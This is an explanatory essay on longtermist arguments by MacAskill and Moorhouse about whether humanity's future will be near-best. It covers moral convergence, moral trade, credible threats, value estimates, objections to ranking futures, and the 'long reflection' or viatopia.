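A narrow target matters less if people aim at it carefully. An online essay, which its author no longer endorses, argues that they probably wouldn't. It uses the term "governance problem" for the difficulty of getting whoever controls a superintelligence to use it nearly as well as possible. The essay considers an offer under which civilisation lasts ten billion years on Earth and almost everyone's life is better than the best life anyone has lived so far, but people may never use anything outside the solar system. The author thought almost any group of today's leaders would accept, while wiser versions of them might regard the deal as the greatest catastrophe ever.

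The offer is artificial, and people who think there is a low limit to how good a future can be would have no reason to regret accepting it. More generally, a future could fall short of what was possible without anyone intending harm, because voters and legislators mostly pursue familiar goals and few people campaign for making the best use of distant galaxies.

More optimistic people hope that time and better advice would lead everyone to agree on what is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this hope seriously in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. With superintelligent help, each person could run billions of simulated deliberations, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. AI could also help resolve the factual disagreements behind many moral disputes.

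They still think it unlikely that most people would reach the right view and act on it. Today's agreement is mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has as much of these as they want, people have to decide what to use them for. Small differences could also grow. Two people who each walk 10 metres from the same spot are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. If views wander at random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. Good arguments might pull them together instead, and the analogy doesn't show which effect is stronger.

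People might also ignore the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Someone might buy her partner a birthday present even though she suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she would give the money to strangers instead.

Part of the disagreement is about whether there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone believes, as moral realists think. If there are, people who reflect may well arrive at the same answer, but it could be so strange that they don't want to act on it. If there aren't, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points to reach the same answer. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would, to agree fully, have to choose the same experiences from a vast range that nobody has yet had. This is a good reason not to expect complete agreement, but a substantial minority could still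 come to agree.

Wealth may not make people much more altruistic either, even if it gives them everything they want for themselves. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Their giving is a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20% to 50%, because they reinvest most of their income. Some people might also always want more for themselves, such as more galaxies to add to a collection.

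People could even come to agree for a bad reason. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers, whose character a handful of companies currently determine. If billions of people relied on similar advisers, their values might converge on whatever those companies had trained into the advisers.

### Moral trade

People who never agree might still each get most of what they want. In a moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering.

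MacAskill gives a larger example, in which environmentalists want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians want to spread joy as widely as possible. If the environmentalists take the Earth and the utilitarians take the distant galaxies, both get nearly everything they care about. Superintelligence could make such deals easier by finding them, drafting them and making them unbreakable. MacAskill considers such deals the most likely way to get close to a eutopia.

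Trade works less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Suppose two groups each want every galaxy for a different kind of life. If they split the galaxies evenly, each gets 50% of what it wants. They can do better only if some mixture suits both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, each might consider beings that are both blissful and wise 80% as good as its ideal. But if the groups worship different gods, there may be no such mixture.

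The outcome then depends on how many resources people with the right values start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that if 1 person in 100 has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about 1 in 10 of the people who always want more resources. If everyone in that group had equal resources, the altruists would control about a tenth of the group's total, and they might still disagree about what to do with it.

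### Threats

The same contracts that make trade reliable could make threats credible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or not, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

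If people did carry out threats, even a small number could be enough to ruin the future. Suppose 1% of all resources goes into producing whatever the victims consider worst, and the rest goes to good uses. If good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. If the bad counts 100 times as much, the total is

99 − 100 = −1

which is worse than extinction. Laws against blackmail already exist, but it is hard to say exactly which demands count as threats, and groups that profit from threats might not accept a law against them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem in depth. Researchers publish little about it, partly because publicity could encourage threats.

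Trade could fail in other ways too. A majority might ban something that only a minority values, or a few people might hold all the power, which would make it less likely that anyone would bargain for the right values.

### What the estimates imply

MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will be worth 5% to 10% of the best feasible one on average. He put it below 1% in his 2022 book, but the possibility of partial agreement and trade made him more hopeful. The guess does not account for the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

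In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses an illustrative calculation to show why he thinks these numbers matter. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best possible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

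The comparison is between fully ensuring survival and fully ensuring a good future, and nobody has a complete solution to either. If the value of the future is the product of how well five requirements are met, and each is half met, perfecting one of them raises that value only from about 3% to 6% of its maximum. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that improving the future and ensuring survival are roughly similar priorities.

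### Refusing to rank futures

Some critics object to assigning the future a numerical value at all. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of MacAskill's book, objects that he reduces people, animals and the natural world to "calculations about value maximization". An essay in The Philosopher calls this the problem of "moral accounting" and notes that MacAskill relies on decision theory to assign amounts of value to outcomes so that he can rank them.

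Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable views can't express a future's value as a percentage of the possible value. Their argument covers only views that can compare any two futures and that meet the other standard conditions for using gambles to measure value. Someone might think that a small, traditional society on Earth is neither better nor worse than a galaxy of digital minds, nor exactly as good. For her, it would be meaningless to say that a future achieves 3% of the possible value. She could still believe that mistreating digital minds or banning valuable ways of life would be terrible, so much of their list of possible errors doesn't depend on the percentages.

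People who are willing to rank futures but unsure which ranking is right must also decide how to put different moral views on a common scale. Suppose a cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. A riskier plan offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the cautious plan wins easily under one method of setting the scale, wins narrowly under another, and loses badly under a third. They tentatively prefer methods that give more weight to views that set no upper limit on value, but they draw no strong conclusion.

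In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers, Moorhouse argued that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one need not be barren, because the joy and discovery in it would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. One reader argued that society should therefore aim for steady, reliable improvement, because it would probably miss a distant ideal anyway.

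### The long reflection

If people don't know which future is best, they could postpone the choice. MacAskill and Ord have promoted a "long reflection", which Forethought describes as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. They would make permanent decisions, such as who owns other galaxies, afterwards. By Ord's figures, waiting would put only a tiny part of the reachable universe out of reach.

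MacAskill now prefers a broader idea he calls viatopia, a state from which society could steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and many futures would remain open. He compares a society in this state to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

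One criticism is that the pause would not last. Suppose 200 countries agree to it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that all of them keep it for a century is about 14%. If the first country to break the agreement could claim most of the nearby stars, each country would also have a reason to fear that another was about to break it.

Preventing this would take an authority strong enough to stop anyone from leaving early, and the reflection could become a form of control. Someone would have to decide which actions counted as permanent, who could take part in the debate and when it was over. Hanson's objection to a world government that protects free debate applies here too. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves warn that a society too anxious about moral error might become overbearing or paranoid, and stifle the openness that moral progress needs.

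A looser version would restrict only a few decisions, such as claims to other star systems, and leave everyday life alone. It would need less enforcement but could miss changes that become permanent through many small steps. It would also have to accommodate people who disagree about what the debate is for. Moorhouse describes some people who want the future to remain recognisably human, and others who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of minds in charge.

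Contributors to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* also disagree about when to pause AI development. One wants a pause now, arguing that people are already losing chances to shape how AI systems reason about ethics. Another estimates that an international pause would plausibly do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with the philosophy. But AI that capable might also make a pause much harder to agree on and enforce.
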